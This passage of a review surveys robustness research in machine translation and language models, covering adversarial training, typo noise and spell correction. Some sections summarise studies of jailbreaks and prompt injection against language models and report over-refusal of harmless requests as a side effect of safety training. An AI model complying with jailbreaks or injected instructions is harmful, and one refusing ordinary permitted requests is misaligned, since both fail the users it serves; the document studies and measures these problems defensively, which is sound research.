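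All these experiments used modest amounts of synthetic text, whereas Edunov and colleagues had back-translated up to 226 million sentences. A model trained on that much data has less need of a regulariser, so it is unclear whether adversarial training would still add a point.

### The same methods in 2026

Developers of large language models now use both answers against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers it should refuse. Searching for real adversarial text during training takes a lot of computation, so some train on shifted embeddings instead. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) address Miyato and colleagues' doubt about this approach, which was that attackers can only type real tokens. For a simplified transformer solving regression problems, they prove an upper bound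 on the error under attack that falls as the shifts used in training get longer. Intuitively, a model that withstands every shift up to a certain length also withstands any replacement token within that distance. In the example, *wieder* is 0.54 away from *erneut*, so if training really covered every shift up to 0.6, it would cover this replacement too.

In practice, training on real text can still work better. *SecPO* (2026) tests defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with embedding attacks, between 2.2% and 7.0% of injections still succeeded across six configurations, compared with 1.8% when it was trained on a fixed set of written attacks.

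Shifting embeddings has a clearer advantage in speech translation, where adversarial recordings take substantial resources to make. In *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained a model to represent a spoken word and its written form in nearly the same way. They replaced parts of the speech representation with the embeddings of wrongly inflected written words, as in "you bring us happy". This raised BLEU on adversarial speech by more than three points on average across four language pairs, which is competitive with training on synthetic adversarial recordings.

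Researchers have also begun to use adversarial search to build harder translation tests. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) uses gradients to make text harder to translate while keeping it fluent. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) describes a language model trained with reinforcement learning to rewrite test sentences so that translation systems translate them less well. Human raters confirmed that the translations were substantially worse, while the rewritten sentences were only moderately less grammatical and natural than the originals.

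## What adversarial training costs and where it fails

Adversarial training alters a source sentence but keeps its original translation, which is correct only if the meaning stays the same. Cheng and colleagues open their AdvGen paper with a Chinese sentence that an ordinary transformer translated as "he is a handicapped person, my daughter is in good health". When they replaced the Chinese word for "he" with the one for "she", the output began "one of her handicapped people". The example shows that the model is brittle, as they say, but the replacement also changes the correct translation from "he" to "she". If AdvGen made the same replacement during training, it would train the model to translate "she" as "he".

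The loss is then lower for a model that ignores the pronoun. Suppose a model uses the pronoun correctly and, with "she" in the source, gives "he" a probability of 0.02. That word adds 3.9 to the loss. If a model ignores the pronoun and gives "he" a probability of 0.5, the word adds only 0.7.

An attack may even favour replacements that change the meaning, because it searches for words that raise the loss, and when a model translates well, few other replacements raise it as much. AdvGen's language model is meant to prevent this, but it proposes words that fit the sentence, and these can still change its meaning. For example, "she" fits almost anywhere that "he" does.

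Cheng and colleagues did not count how many of AdvGen's sentences change meaning, but one of their results suggests that this is a real problem. Raising the share of altered source words from a quarter to a half lowered the score on clean text by 1.6 BLEU. More replacements create more pairs whose source and target no longer match, but they also make the source harder to read, so this evidence is only indirect.

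Ebrahimi and colleagues let their attack on character-level translation introduce a spelling error only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary. This rule excludes changes such as German *nacht* (night) to *nackt* (naked), which should change the translation and so is not a fair attack. The rule doesn't help when an attack replaces whole words, because every candidate is then in the vocabulary.

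### Meaning kept in the source, destroyed in the translation

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, turned this objection into a definition. An adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. To test an attack, they measure both. The first number, s_src, is the similarity between the original and the altered source. The second is the relative fall in the translation's score:

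d = [s(y, y_M) − s(y, ŷ_M)] / s(y, y_M)

Here y is the human translation, y_M is the model's translation of the original sentence, ŷ_M is its translation of the altered one, and s is a similarity score between 0 and 1. If the score does not fall, d is zero. An attack succeeds when s_src + d is greater than 1, meaning that it damaged the translation more than it damaged the source.

In one example, swapping letters in three words of a French sentence about lawsuits reduced the English translation to "de plus." The source similarity was 0.81 and the translation's score fell by 84%, so the attack clearly succeeded. In another, two typos in a short sentence about July 1969 lowered the source similarity to 0.54 but did not lower the translation's score.

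To choose a similarity metric, the researchers had people rate 900 pairs of French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English ones from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning, both well formed). The character-based metric ChrF agreed best with these judgements. Its correlation with the human ratings on the French pairs was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for BLEU.

They then compared three attacks, each of which uses the gradient to change up to three words in a sentence. The first can substitute any word in the vocabulary, and the second only one of the ten words with the nearest embeddings. The third can only swap letters inside a word or repeat its final letter, and the result must not be a known word. For "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unrestricted attack replaced "Pourquoi" with the French word for "building", while the letter attack wrote "Puorquoi". The table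 gives results for a recurrent French-to-English model that reads whole words. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, so an attack succeeds if the sum is above 100.

| Attack | Similarity of altered source | Relative fall in translation score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
| Swapped letters | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |

The unrestricted attack damages the translation most, but it damages the source just as much. Only the letter attack succeeded on average for every model and language tested.

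ChrF probably overrates the letter attack, because it counts shared runs of characters and gives little credit to synonyms. When Michel and colleagues used METEOR, a metric that recognises related words, the nearest-word attack scored higher than letter swaps for preserving the source in Czech and German. ChrF would also miss the pronoun error, because replacing "he" with "she" in a long sentence leaves nearly all of its character runs intact. The definition is sound, but the automatic version of it detects nonsense better than it detects small changes of meaning.

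### Does clean translation get worse?

For adversarial training, Michel and colleagues mixed the loss on the original sentence x with the loss on its altered version x̂:

L′(x, y) = (1 − α) NLL(x, y) + α NLL(x̂, y)

NLL is the usual negative log probability of the human translation y. With α = 1 the model trains only on altered sentences, and with α = 0.5 the original and altered sentences count equally. The table averages the reported results for translation from Czech, German and French into English.

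| Altered sentences in training | α | BLEU on clean text | Relative fall under the letter attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Any word replaced | 1 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
| Any word replaced | 0.5 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| Swapped letters | 1 | 28.9 | 16.5 |
| Swapped letters | 0.5 | 29.3 | 18.9 |

Training only on sentences with arbitrary replacements lowered BLEU on clean text by 1.4 points, while training only on sentences with swapped letters did not lower it. Adding the original sentences removed nearly all of the loss. This would be expected if the mismatched pairs caused the loss, because half of the training signal is then correct.

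The robustness column is less convincing. The researchers tested both kinds of model only against the letter attack, which the better models had trained on. The table doesn't show how the other models would have done against arbitrary replacements. These models also take whole words as input, so any misspelled word becomes the same "unknown" token. Training on swapped letters therefore teaches them mainly to translate sentences with gaps. A model that uses subword tokens receives fragments of the misspelled word instead. Michel and colleagues attacked such models but did not retrain them.

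Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their character-level model needed clean sentence pairs alongside the adversarial ones to reach a good BLEU score. With those pairs included, adversarial training lowered the score on clean text by 0.4 points in French and 0.9 in Czech, and left it unchanged in German.

The two results are consistent because the attacks change different amounts of each sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed every word, so a model trained only on their adversarial examples would hardly ever see a correctly spelled word. Michel and colleagues changed at most three words, so most of each sentence stayed intact even with α = 1. Adversarial training therefore does little harm to the translation of clean text if the altered sentence still means what its translation says and much of it is undamaged. When either condition fails, training on clean copies of the sentences as well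 makes up for most of the harm. AdvGen's gains on clean text are consistent with this, because they came mostly from altering the decoder's input, which leaves the source and its translation matched.

### Robust against which attack?

In the character-level experiments, training on letters chosen by gradient helped with natural misspellings and keyboard typos but did little for French words with all their letters scrambled. On those, the adversarially trained model scored only 7.8 BLEU, compared with 4.8 for the ordinary model and 36.1 for a model trained on scrambled words. Ebrahimi and colleagues got the best overall result by choosing half of the noisy examples by gradient and making the other half from natural misspellings and scrambled words. This model scored 34.4 on scrambled words, 30.0 under the gradient attack and 37.8 on clean text. Compared with the model whose noisy examples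 were all chosen by gradient, it lost about two points under the gradient attack and gained almost 27 on scrambled words.

Most published robustness scores for translation, including AdvGen's, come from tests that resemble the training. Models trained on letter swaps were tested on letter swaps, and the character-level models were tested on the same four edits, chosen in the same way, as in training. Such tests show that the training worked, but they give little evidence of how a model handles errors nobody planned for.

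An average BLEU score can also hide the failures that matter most. Ebrahimi and colleagues built attacks with a specific aim, such as removing one chosen word from the translation or replacing it with another. One attack changed "therapist" to "psychopath" and left the rest of the sentence almost the same. To remove a word when translating from French, the gradient attack had to change 1.9 letters on average, while random edits had to change 7.7. Random edits were often nearly as effective at causing general damage, so the gradient helps an attacker most in attacks with a specific aim. The researchers tested their adversarially trained models only against general damage, so their tests leave open whether the training protects a single important word.

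Adversarial training can also make a model look more robust than it is. It can change the loss around the training examples so that the gradient no longer points towards damaging changes, even though those changes still exist. Gradient attacks then fail, but attacks that try changes one by one, or reuse changes found by attacking another model, may still succeed. Researchers usually check for this by attacking the trained model with slower, more thorough methods, including some that need no gradients.

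The translation papers did not run this check. Ebrahimi and colleagues had a slower attack that recomputes the gradient after each change, but they tested their trained models with the quick version, which picks all its changes at once, so their scores of around 30 BLEU under attack are upper limits. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to lower a chosen metric, such as BLEU, while preserving the meaning of the source. Such an attacker would be a harder test for these models than the one they trained against.

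### Language models that refuse too much

Researchers have tested adversarial training more severely on large language models, where the attacks are jailbreaks. The aim there is different. A translation model should give the same output when a harmless error appears in its input, whereas a language model should refuse a harmful request however someone words it. Most of these methods shift the embeddings x of a harmful request by a δ that makes a harmful answer more likely, and then train the model to lower

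L = log P(harmful answer | x + δ) − log P(refusal | x + δ)

A separate loss on ordinary conversations is supposed to keep the model useful, since without it a model could do well by refusing everything. Over-refusal is like ignoring the pronoun because in both cases the model meets its training objective by relying less on what the input means.

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of choosing the training attacks in *MixAT*. For each model they tried 40 harmful requests, both directly and with six kinds of attack. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer from Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It also shows the percentage that Zephyr answered out of 250 harmless requests that look a little like harmful ones.

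| Trained against | Optimised token strings | Persuasive rewordings | Any of the seven methods | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0 | 87.5 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Optimised token strings | 0 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Shifted embeddings | 12.5 | 25.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Persuasive rewordings | 55.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Rewordings with shifted embeddings (MixAT) | 12.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
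| MixAT plus some token strings | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training against token strings stopped token strings completely but left the model open to rewordings, and training against rewordings did the reverse. In both cases, more than three quarters of the harmful requests still succeeded with at least one attack method. Training on shifted embeddings stopped every direct request, but other attacks still got through. The model's gradients may have become misleading, or the shifts may never have covered those attacks. The second seems more likely, because adding rewordings to the same procedure closed most of the gap.

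The main drawback is reduced helpfulness, which a knowledge test can miss. With MixAT, Zephyr's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed at around 56%, but the model refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Larger models had the same problem. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, MixAT reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded with at least one attack method from 100% to 7.5%, and MMLU fell only from 81.1% to 80.7%. But the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 99% to 47%, and its score for open-ended conversation fell from 85 to 70.

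How much usefulness a model loses depends on the training method, however. On Zephyr, MixAT produced a safer and more helpful model than training on shifted embeddings alone or training against token strings. Dékány and colleagues also adjusted the balance between robustness and usefulness after training by scaling the small set of additional weights that their method trains. Multiplying these weights by a factor between 0.5 and 1 kept much of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. With factors above 1, the model began to refuse too much.

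### Requests nobody trained on

A model that resists elaborate attacks can still fail on a simple rewording. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still answer some harmful requests when a user puts them in the past tense or translates them into another language. These rewordings are ordinary sentences that nobody had to search for against a particular model.

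Hu and colleagues trace this to the min-max objective, which should average the loss over every request people might write but in practice averages it over a fixed collection. Better attacks find more damaging changes to each collected request, but they don't help with requests far from all of them. Hu and colleagues therefore use a second language model to write many varied requests and apply embedding shifts to them. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that the gap between the loss they train on and the loss over all possible requests is at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the generated requests differ from real ones. The bound is reassuring only if ε is small, and ε seems hard to measure without access to everything people might write.

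Another way to improve adversarial training is to concentrate on the attacks that still work. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) weights each training example by e^(L/τ), where L is the example's loss and τ sets how uneven the weights are. An example with a loss of 3 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 1 when τ = 1, but only 1.2 times as much when τ = 10. The method adjusts τ during training.

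The results vary a lot between models:

| Model and base method | Successful attacks, before and after reweighting | Simple harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, preference training | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95.0% |
| Zephyr, preference training | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama 3, embedding shifts | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65.0% |
| Llama 3, MixAT | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90.0% → 100% |

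The preference training in the first two rows also uses embedding shifts, but trains the model to prefer a safe answer to a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues name the Llama 3 model that refused a third of the simple questions as the main exception to a good record, although Zephyr lost more. With only 40 of these questions, each one counts for 2.5 points, but drops of 35 and 50 points are too large to be chance. The last row shows that reweighting need not make a model less helpful. Zhang and colleagues caution that giving more weight to difficult training examples does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

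Latent adversarial training applies the shifts to the activations inside the network instead of to the embeddings, and its results are just as mixed. When Dékány and colleagues applied it to Zephyr with the original code, one version still gave harmful answers to more than half of the harmful requests under at least one attack, and its MMLU score fell from 56% to 23%, no better than guessing among four answers. Another version still answered 93% of the harmless requests but gave harmful answers to nearly all the harmful ones under at least one attack. Poor settings may partly explain these results, because a latent-trained Llama 3 model released by other researchers did much better. It gave harmful answers to 40% of harmful requests, and its MMLU score was 2.5 points below the original model's.

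Newer work has begun to report the drawbacks separately. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) gives separate scores for resistance to jailbreaks, refusals of harmless borderline requests and general usefulness. This makes it harder to present a model as safe when it refuses almost everything.

### The price of a stronger attack

Adversarial training can add little to the time it takes to train a translation model. AdvGen adds at most 20%, and the method of Michel and colleagues less than doubles it. Both save time by weakening the attack. AdvGen considers only a short list of candidates, and Michel and colleagues pick three replacements at once instead of checking the effect of each before choosing the next. A more thorough search would come closer to the worst case but take longer.

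The same trade-off is much steeper for language models. Earlier researchers trained Zephyr against optimised token strings in 16 hours on eight graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $192. MixAT took four hours on two processors, or about $11. Adding token strings to a tenth of MixAT's training examples raised training time on a single newer processor from about two hours to 16, even though the search for each string ran for only a fifth as many steps as in testing. The added strings cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded with at least one attack method from 15% to 7.5%, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests.

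Generating all the attacks before training would take less compute, but it works poorly. When Dékány and colleagues generated the training attacks once, against the original model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded roughly doubled for both Zephyr and Llama 3. The model changes during training, so the old attacks no longer exploit its weak points.

Adversarial training can also require a lot of data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples, and reports comparable robustness with about a thousandth of that by training on abstract personality traits instead of specific harmful behaviours. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces computation by learning small adjustments to the model's internal activations instead of retraining all its parameters. These adjustments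 work best outside the very late layers.

### Learning to distrust a dictionary

A recent translation experiment involves a similar trade-off without any adversarial training. Language models can translate idioms better if a program first looks up the meaning and supplies it as a hint. For the Finnish *kankkulan kaivoon*, literally "to Kankkula's well", the correct hint is "down the drain". But the lookup can return a wrong meaning. In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave models correct hints and several kinds of wrong ones, including hints with the opposite meaning, such as "to good use". GPT-4o-mini then scored how faithfully each translation conveyed the idiom, on a scale from 0 to 3.

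They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on examples that paired opposite hints with correct translations. They call one of their methods "adversarial", but they did not choose the hints for their effect on the model, so this is fine-tuning on noise.

| Fine-tuning examples | French to English, correct hint | French, opposite hint | Hindi to English, correct hint | Hindi, opposite hint |
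|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| No hints | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Opposite hints and no hints | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Opposite, correct and no hints | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Compared with fine-tuning without hints, training on opposite hints made the model much less likely to follow wrong hints, but also less able to benefit from correct ones. Including correct hints in the training reduced this drawback, as including clean sentences does in adversarial training. A method that requires no training, which suppresses a hint if it makes the model less certain, had a similar drawback. For Hindi, it lowered the score with correct hints from 2.1 to 1.5.

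The model was more selective about hints after training on opposite ones. After fine-tuning without hints, it adopted 44% of the correct French hints and 49% of the opposite ones. After training on opposite hints, it adopted 30% of the correct hints and 11% of the opposite ones, so it still rejected many hints that would have helped.

Whether this helps overall depends on how often the lookup is wrong. For French, training on opposite hints lowers the score by 0.2 points when the hint is correct and raises it by 0.7 when the hint is opposite, so it helps overall if more than about a fifth of the hints are opposite. For Hindi, where the model has learned fewer idioms and needs the hints more, the loss is 0.5 and the gain is 0.4, so more than half the hints would have to be opposite. Including correct hints in the training lowers these thresholds to roughly one in seven for French and two in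 five for Hindi.

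## The case that large pretrained models are robust without special training

Noise training and adversarial training both add training time, and they add more as models get larger. A character-level architecture can't be added to an existing subword model. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Ben Peters and André Martins therefore asked whether translation still needs these remedies. They repeated the kind of test in which misspellings had ruined the output of systems from Belinkov and Bisk's time, and found that newer systems held up far better.

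### Four systems and four kinds of typo

Peters and Martins compared four different systems. The OPUS-MT models are small transformers, with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch on a single language pair. The version of NLLB they tested has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on text in 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model built on Meta's Llama 2 and then trained for translation. The fourth system is OpenAI's GPT-3.5. None of the three open systems used a technique designed for robustness. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-3.5, so that model's results are weak evidence about what makes a model robust.

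Peters and Martins automatically misspelled between 10% and 100% of the words in the Flores-200 test set by swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, doubling one, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard for that language. They measured how much each system's COMET score changed from its score on clean text at each noise level, and fitted a line through zero to these changes. The slope of this line, which they call COMET-slope, estimates the change in score if every word contained an error. A slope of −20 means a loss of about 2 points when one word in ten is misspelled.

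The table gives COMET-slopes for English to German.

| System | COMET on clean text | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 84.61 | −73.61 | −69.40 | −56.35 | −74.13 |
| NLLB | 87.82 | −22.45 | −22.13 | −3.73 | −26.20 |
| Tower | 88.21 | −19.42 | −18.42 | −3.21 | −28.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | −3.89 | −6.59 | −1.14 | −8.19 |

When every word is misspelled, OPUS-MT produces almost nothing usable, while GPT-3.5 loses only a few points. The German results slightly favor the newer systems, because clean scores differ most in that direction, by 3.9 points. French to English is a fairer comparison. OPUS-MT, NLLB and GPT-3.5 scored almost the same on clean French text (89.21, 89.25 and 89.45), but their slopes for swapped letters were −66.0, −20.8 and −5.9.

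Flores-200 is public, so GPT-3.5 may have trained on it, and a model that has memorised a sentence might recognise it despite the typos. But memorisation should also have raised its score on clean text, which for French was only 0.2 points above OPUS-MT's.

English Reddit comments have only about 2.2 misspellings per 100 words. If the linear trends hold at such low rates, which the experiment did not test, swapped letters would lower OPUS-MT's English-to-German score by about 1.6 COMET points, NLLB's by 0.5 and GPT-3.5's by less than 0.1. People usually prefer the higher-scoring system when the gap is about one COMET point, so a user might notice the difference between OPUS-MT and the others even at this rate.

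The newer systems also fail less visibly. As more letters were swapped in French sentences, NLLB's English output stayed fluent while its COMET score fell. Someone who cannot read French would have no sign that the translation was wrong.

### Size and the number of languages

OPUS-MT is the smallest of the four systems and the only one not trained on many languages, so either difference might explain its weakness. To find out, Peters and Martins tested three more models on English to French with swapped letters: two smaller versions of NLLB, with 1.3 billion and 600 million parameters, and M2M, an earlier multilingual translation model with 1.2 billion.

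M2M lost nearly as much as OPUS-MT, while the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model behaved much like the 3.3-billion one. M2M and the smaller of these two NLLB models are almost the same size and both multilingual, so neither that size nor being multilingual is enough to make a model robust. Size may still help, since the smallest NLLB model fell between the extremes, but its developers had distilled it from a 54-billion-parameter model, so it differs in training as well as in size.

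Later studies of language models are consistent with this. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models on translation, reading, reasoning and mathematics. The table shows how much of their average score the instruction-tuned models lost when 10% of the words contained a typo.

| Family (billions of parameters) | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
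|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 3 (1.7, 4, 8) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

In two families the larger models lost a smaller share, and in the third there was no trend. Size is a poor predictor of robustness between families. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions containing typos, and Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion was more robust than Microsoft's Phi-4 with 14 billion. Gemma 2 scored higher with typos than without on one benchmark, so some of the smaller differences are probably chance. The Phi-4 result is less likely to be chance, because Phi-4 had the largest drop on a reasoning benchmark with each of the three kinds of typo, up to 9.8%.

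A larger model therefore tends to be more robust than a smaller one from the same developers, but how a model is trained seems to matter more than its size.

### What a typo does to the tokens

Some tokenisers break a misspelled word into more pieces than others do. When every English word contained a keyboard typo, the average number of tokens per word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS-MT, from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. The extra tokens slow translation down, even when the typo removes a letter.

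The OPUS-MT tokeniser is the most sensitive to noise, which may partly explain that system's poor robustness. Tokeniser sensitivity cannot explain the rest of the ranking, because NLLB's tokens change less than GPT-3.5's, yet GPT-3.5 is much more robust.

Korean is a better test of the idea. Tower and GPT-3.5 split Korean into small pieces, at 6.4 and 4.2 tokens per word, while OPUS-MT uses 1.8, so a small change to a word leaves more of its other tokens intact. When letters were swapped, the overlap between the clean and noisy tokens, scored out of 100, was 50 for Tower and 40 for GPT-3.5, compared with 28 for NLLB and 22 for OPUS-MT. Yet GPT-3.5 had a slope of −20.9, by far its worst for swapped letters, and Tower did slightly worse than NLLB. This is evidence against the idea that intact tokens are what matter, since both language models should then have done especially well on misspelled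 Korean. But a tokeniser also splits a language into small pieces when it had little of that language to learn from, so the models' weak Korean may be hiding a real benefit from intact tokens.

### Typos in the pretraining text

The models may be robust because they were pretrained on a lot of misspelled text. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "See you on Thrusday at noon". The words after the typo are the same as they would be after "Thursday", so a model that learns to predict them gets a lower loss if it treats the two spellings alike. This amounts to unplanned noise training, with errors that real people make scattered through mostly correct text. Karpukhin and colleagues also got good results with a mild mixture of varied errors.

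Peters and Martins don't establish the cause, but one pattern in their results fits this explanation. Tower, whose base model learned mostly from English text, had slopes between −17 and −19 for swapped letters when translating out of English, and between −26 and −29 when translating into it. The typos are always in the source, so misspelled English did less damage than misspelled German, French, Korean or Portuguese. NLLB, whose training data was spread far more evenly across languages, showed no consistent difference between the two directions. Zhao and colleagues also found Gemma more robust when translating from English than into it. Averaged over all their tasks, Gemma's performance didn't drop on English at a 10% typo rate, but it dropped about 10% on Arabic, Bengali and Hindi. It also dropped 12% on Russian, which is plentiful on the web, so the amount of text in a language can't fully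 explain the differences.

The Phi models did badly on noisy questions. Kodavali and Singh suspect that this is because the models' developers relied heavily on synthetic and carefully filtered text, which contains few typos. The smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, lost 10.6% on a general knowledge test, the most of any model. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had a similar drop on the same test, so the explanation is far from certain.

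Zhao and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using a program that imitates typing errors by hitting neighbouring keys and swapping only letters typed by different hands. People judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these errors to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the program ignored the keyboard. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters translated better with the natural-looking errors. With 70% of words misspelled, it scored 29.7, against 24.2 with errors that ignored the keyboard. Zhao and colleagues suggest that similar typos appeared in the model's pretraining data. Yet real people's corrections from Wikipedia's edit history lowered the score further, to 22.5. That collection also contains edits that replace a word with one of different meaning, and exposure to typos would not help a model handle those.

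Instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, does not seem to add to this robustness. In the same study, it raised scores on clean text, but under noise the tuned models often lost as many points as the untuned ones, or more. Putting more worked examples in the prompt did not help either. Settling whether the robustness comes from typos in the training text would require training the same model twice, once on the original text and once on a corrected copy. None of these studies did this.

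### Newer models still lose something

The systems that Peters and Martins tested are old. Their version of GPT-3.5 dates from November 2023. Later work covers newer open models, though mostly on tasks other than translation, and suggests that typos are still a problem, but a smaller one.

The effect of typos depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues found that a few typos hardly affected how well models judged whether one sentence follows from another, while accuracy on mathematical word problems fell sharply. Averaged over the Qwen models, it dropped from around 40% to around 27% when 70% of words had errors. The effect on translation was in between. The same Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 35.4 with 10% of words misspelled, 31.4 with 40% and 29.7 with 70%.

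At noise rates closer to those in ordinary writing, the losses are small. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on seven French tasks, none of them translation. They removed apostrophes from about 5% of words, removed accents from about 10%, or added typos to about 10%. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average, and less in the larger models of each family. Typos lowered accuracy the most, by up to 4.0 points.

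However, a larger model can keep choosing the right answer while assigning it a lower probability, which accuracy does not measure. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half as much accuracy as the 14-billion-parameter one, but its average negative log probability for the correct answer rose more, by 0.023 compared with 0.018.

None of these three studies of newer models tested one with more than 32 billion parameters, so they don't cover the largest current models. The largest models would probably handle plain typos at least as well, since typos reduced GPT-3.5's translation quality very little three years ago.

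### Reddit and Twitter

Real posts are a harder test because they also contain slang and unfamiliar subjects. Peters and Martins ran their systems on MTNT, the Reddit collection, but it has no corrected copies of its sentences. They therefore added MultiLexNorm, a collection of hand-corrected posts, mostly from Twitter. In the three languages they used, 7% to 9% of the words were non-standard. MultiLexNorm has no reference translations, so they scored each system's translations of the original and corrected posts with a metric related to COMET that needs no reference, and reported the difference between the two scores.

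| System | Reddit, English to French | Reddit, French to English | Loss from errors on Twitter, English to German | Loss from errors on Twitter, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 77.5 | 80.1 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| OPUS-MT, also trained on Reddit pairs | 79.4 | 81.7 | – | – |
| NLLB | 79.2 | 80.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| NLLB, also trained on Reddit pairs | 80.9 | 82.6 | – | – |
| Tower | 80.7 | 82.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
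| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 84.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The systems rank much the same on Reddit comments as on artificial typos, but the gaps are far narrower. For English to French, GPT-3.5 led OPUS-MT by 1.1 COMET points on clean text and by 3.8 on Reddit comments. At 2.2 misspellings per 100 words, the two systems' average slopes predict that the gap would widen by about 1.3 points, so by this rough estimate misspellings explain roughly half of the increase. Most of the rest presumably comes from GPT-3.5's better model of how people write online.

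Special training still helped here. After further training on a few tens of thousands of Reddit pairs, the small OPUS-MT model did slightly better than an NLLB model 14 times its size that had not had this training. The same training raised NLLB's score by nearly two points, and it caught up with Tower. Both gains came from training on real Reddit text, without artificial errors.

The Twitter losses isolate the effect of errors better, because each system is compared with itself. However, the metric gives higher scores to standard language, so a system can lose points for correctly keeping an informal post informal in translation. Peters and Martins used this method because they knew of no collection that had original posts, corrected versions and human translations together. The Czech set of Náplava and colleagues has all three, and repeating their test with today's language models would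 be the most useful experiment in this area.

### When it helps to correct the text first

Correcting the source before translation, as Belinkov and Bisk had tried, also works with models that only their developer can retrain. For English, Peters and Martins tried JamSpell, a fast spell checker that looks at three words at a time, and mT5, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that they trained to correct misspellings.

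When at least half the words had artificial typos, correcting them with mT5 raised the English-to-French score of OPUS-MT, the weak system, by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse, since it already handled most of the misspelled words. Correcting text that had no errors lowered scores by at most half a point with JamSpell and about a tenth of a point with mT5.

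On Reddit comments, however, both correctors lowered the score of every system by at least one point, including OPUS-MT. With Tower as the translator, mT5 improved 29% of the translations and worsened 35%, while JamSpell improved 9% and worsened 24%. Both correctors were trained on other kinds of text, which left them poorly prepared for slang. Choosing the best of the three translations for each sentence would have gained about a point, which shows that a corrector could help if it left the right sentences unchanged, but making that choice requires the reference translation.

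A more cautious corrector did better on French. Yu and colleagues accepted only suggestions that restored an apostrophe or accent or corrected a mistyped letter. At the higher error rate, this recovered 0.2 to 0.9 points of accuracy for all six models. The text was standard French with inserted errors, so it had no slang for the corrector to change by mistake. Correction is worth trying when the text is otherwise standard and has many typos, and when the translation model is weak.

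### What counts as an error in a post

Translators disagree about how to handle spellings like "yesss", which a spell checker treats as a mistake but the writer probably intended. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden compared the instructions given to the human translators of four collections of posts. For RoCS-MT, translators worked from a tidied version of each post and wrote standard language. For PFSMB, they corrected the grammar but kept the style, so French *ouiii* became "yesss". A system that keeps such spellings can therefore gain points on PFSMB but lose them on RoCS-MT.

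They then tested NLLB and three language models, with and without the instructions for each collection. Without the instructions, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored higher than NLLB on three of the four collections. On the fourth, which has many tweets that begin with a list of usernames, NLLB led the language models by up to 10 COMET points. Most of that gap arose because Gemma left out the usernames, not because it understood the tweets less well. When the prompt included instructions for handling them, Gemma gained up to 9 points and caught up.

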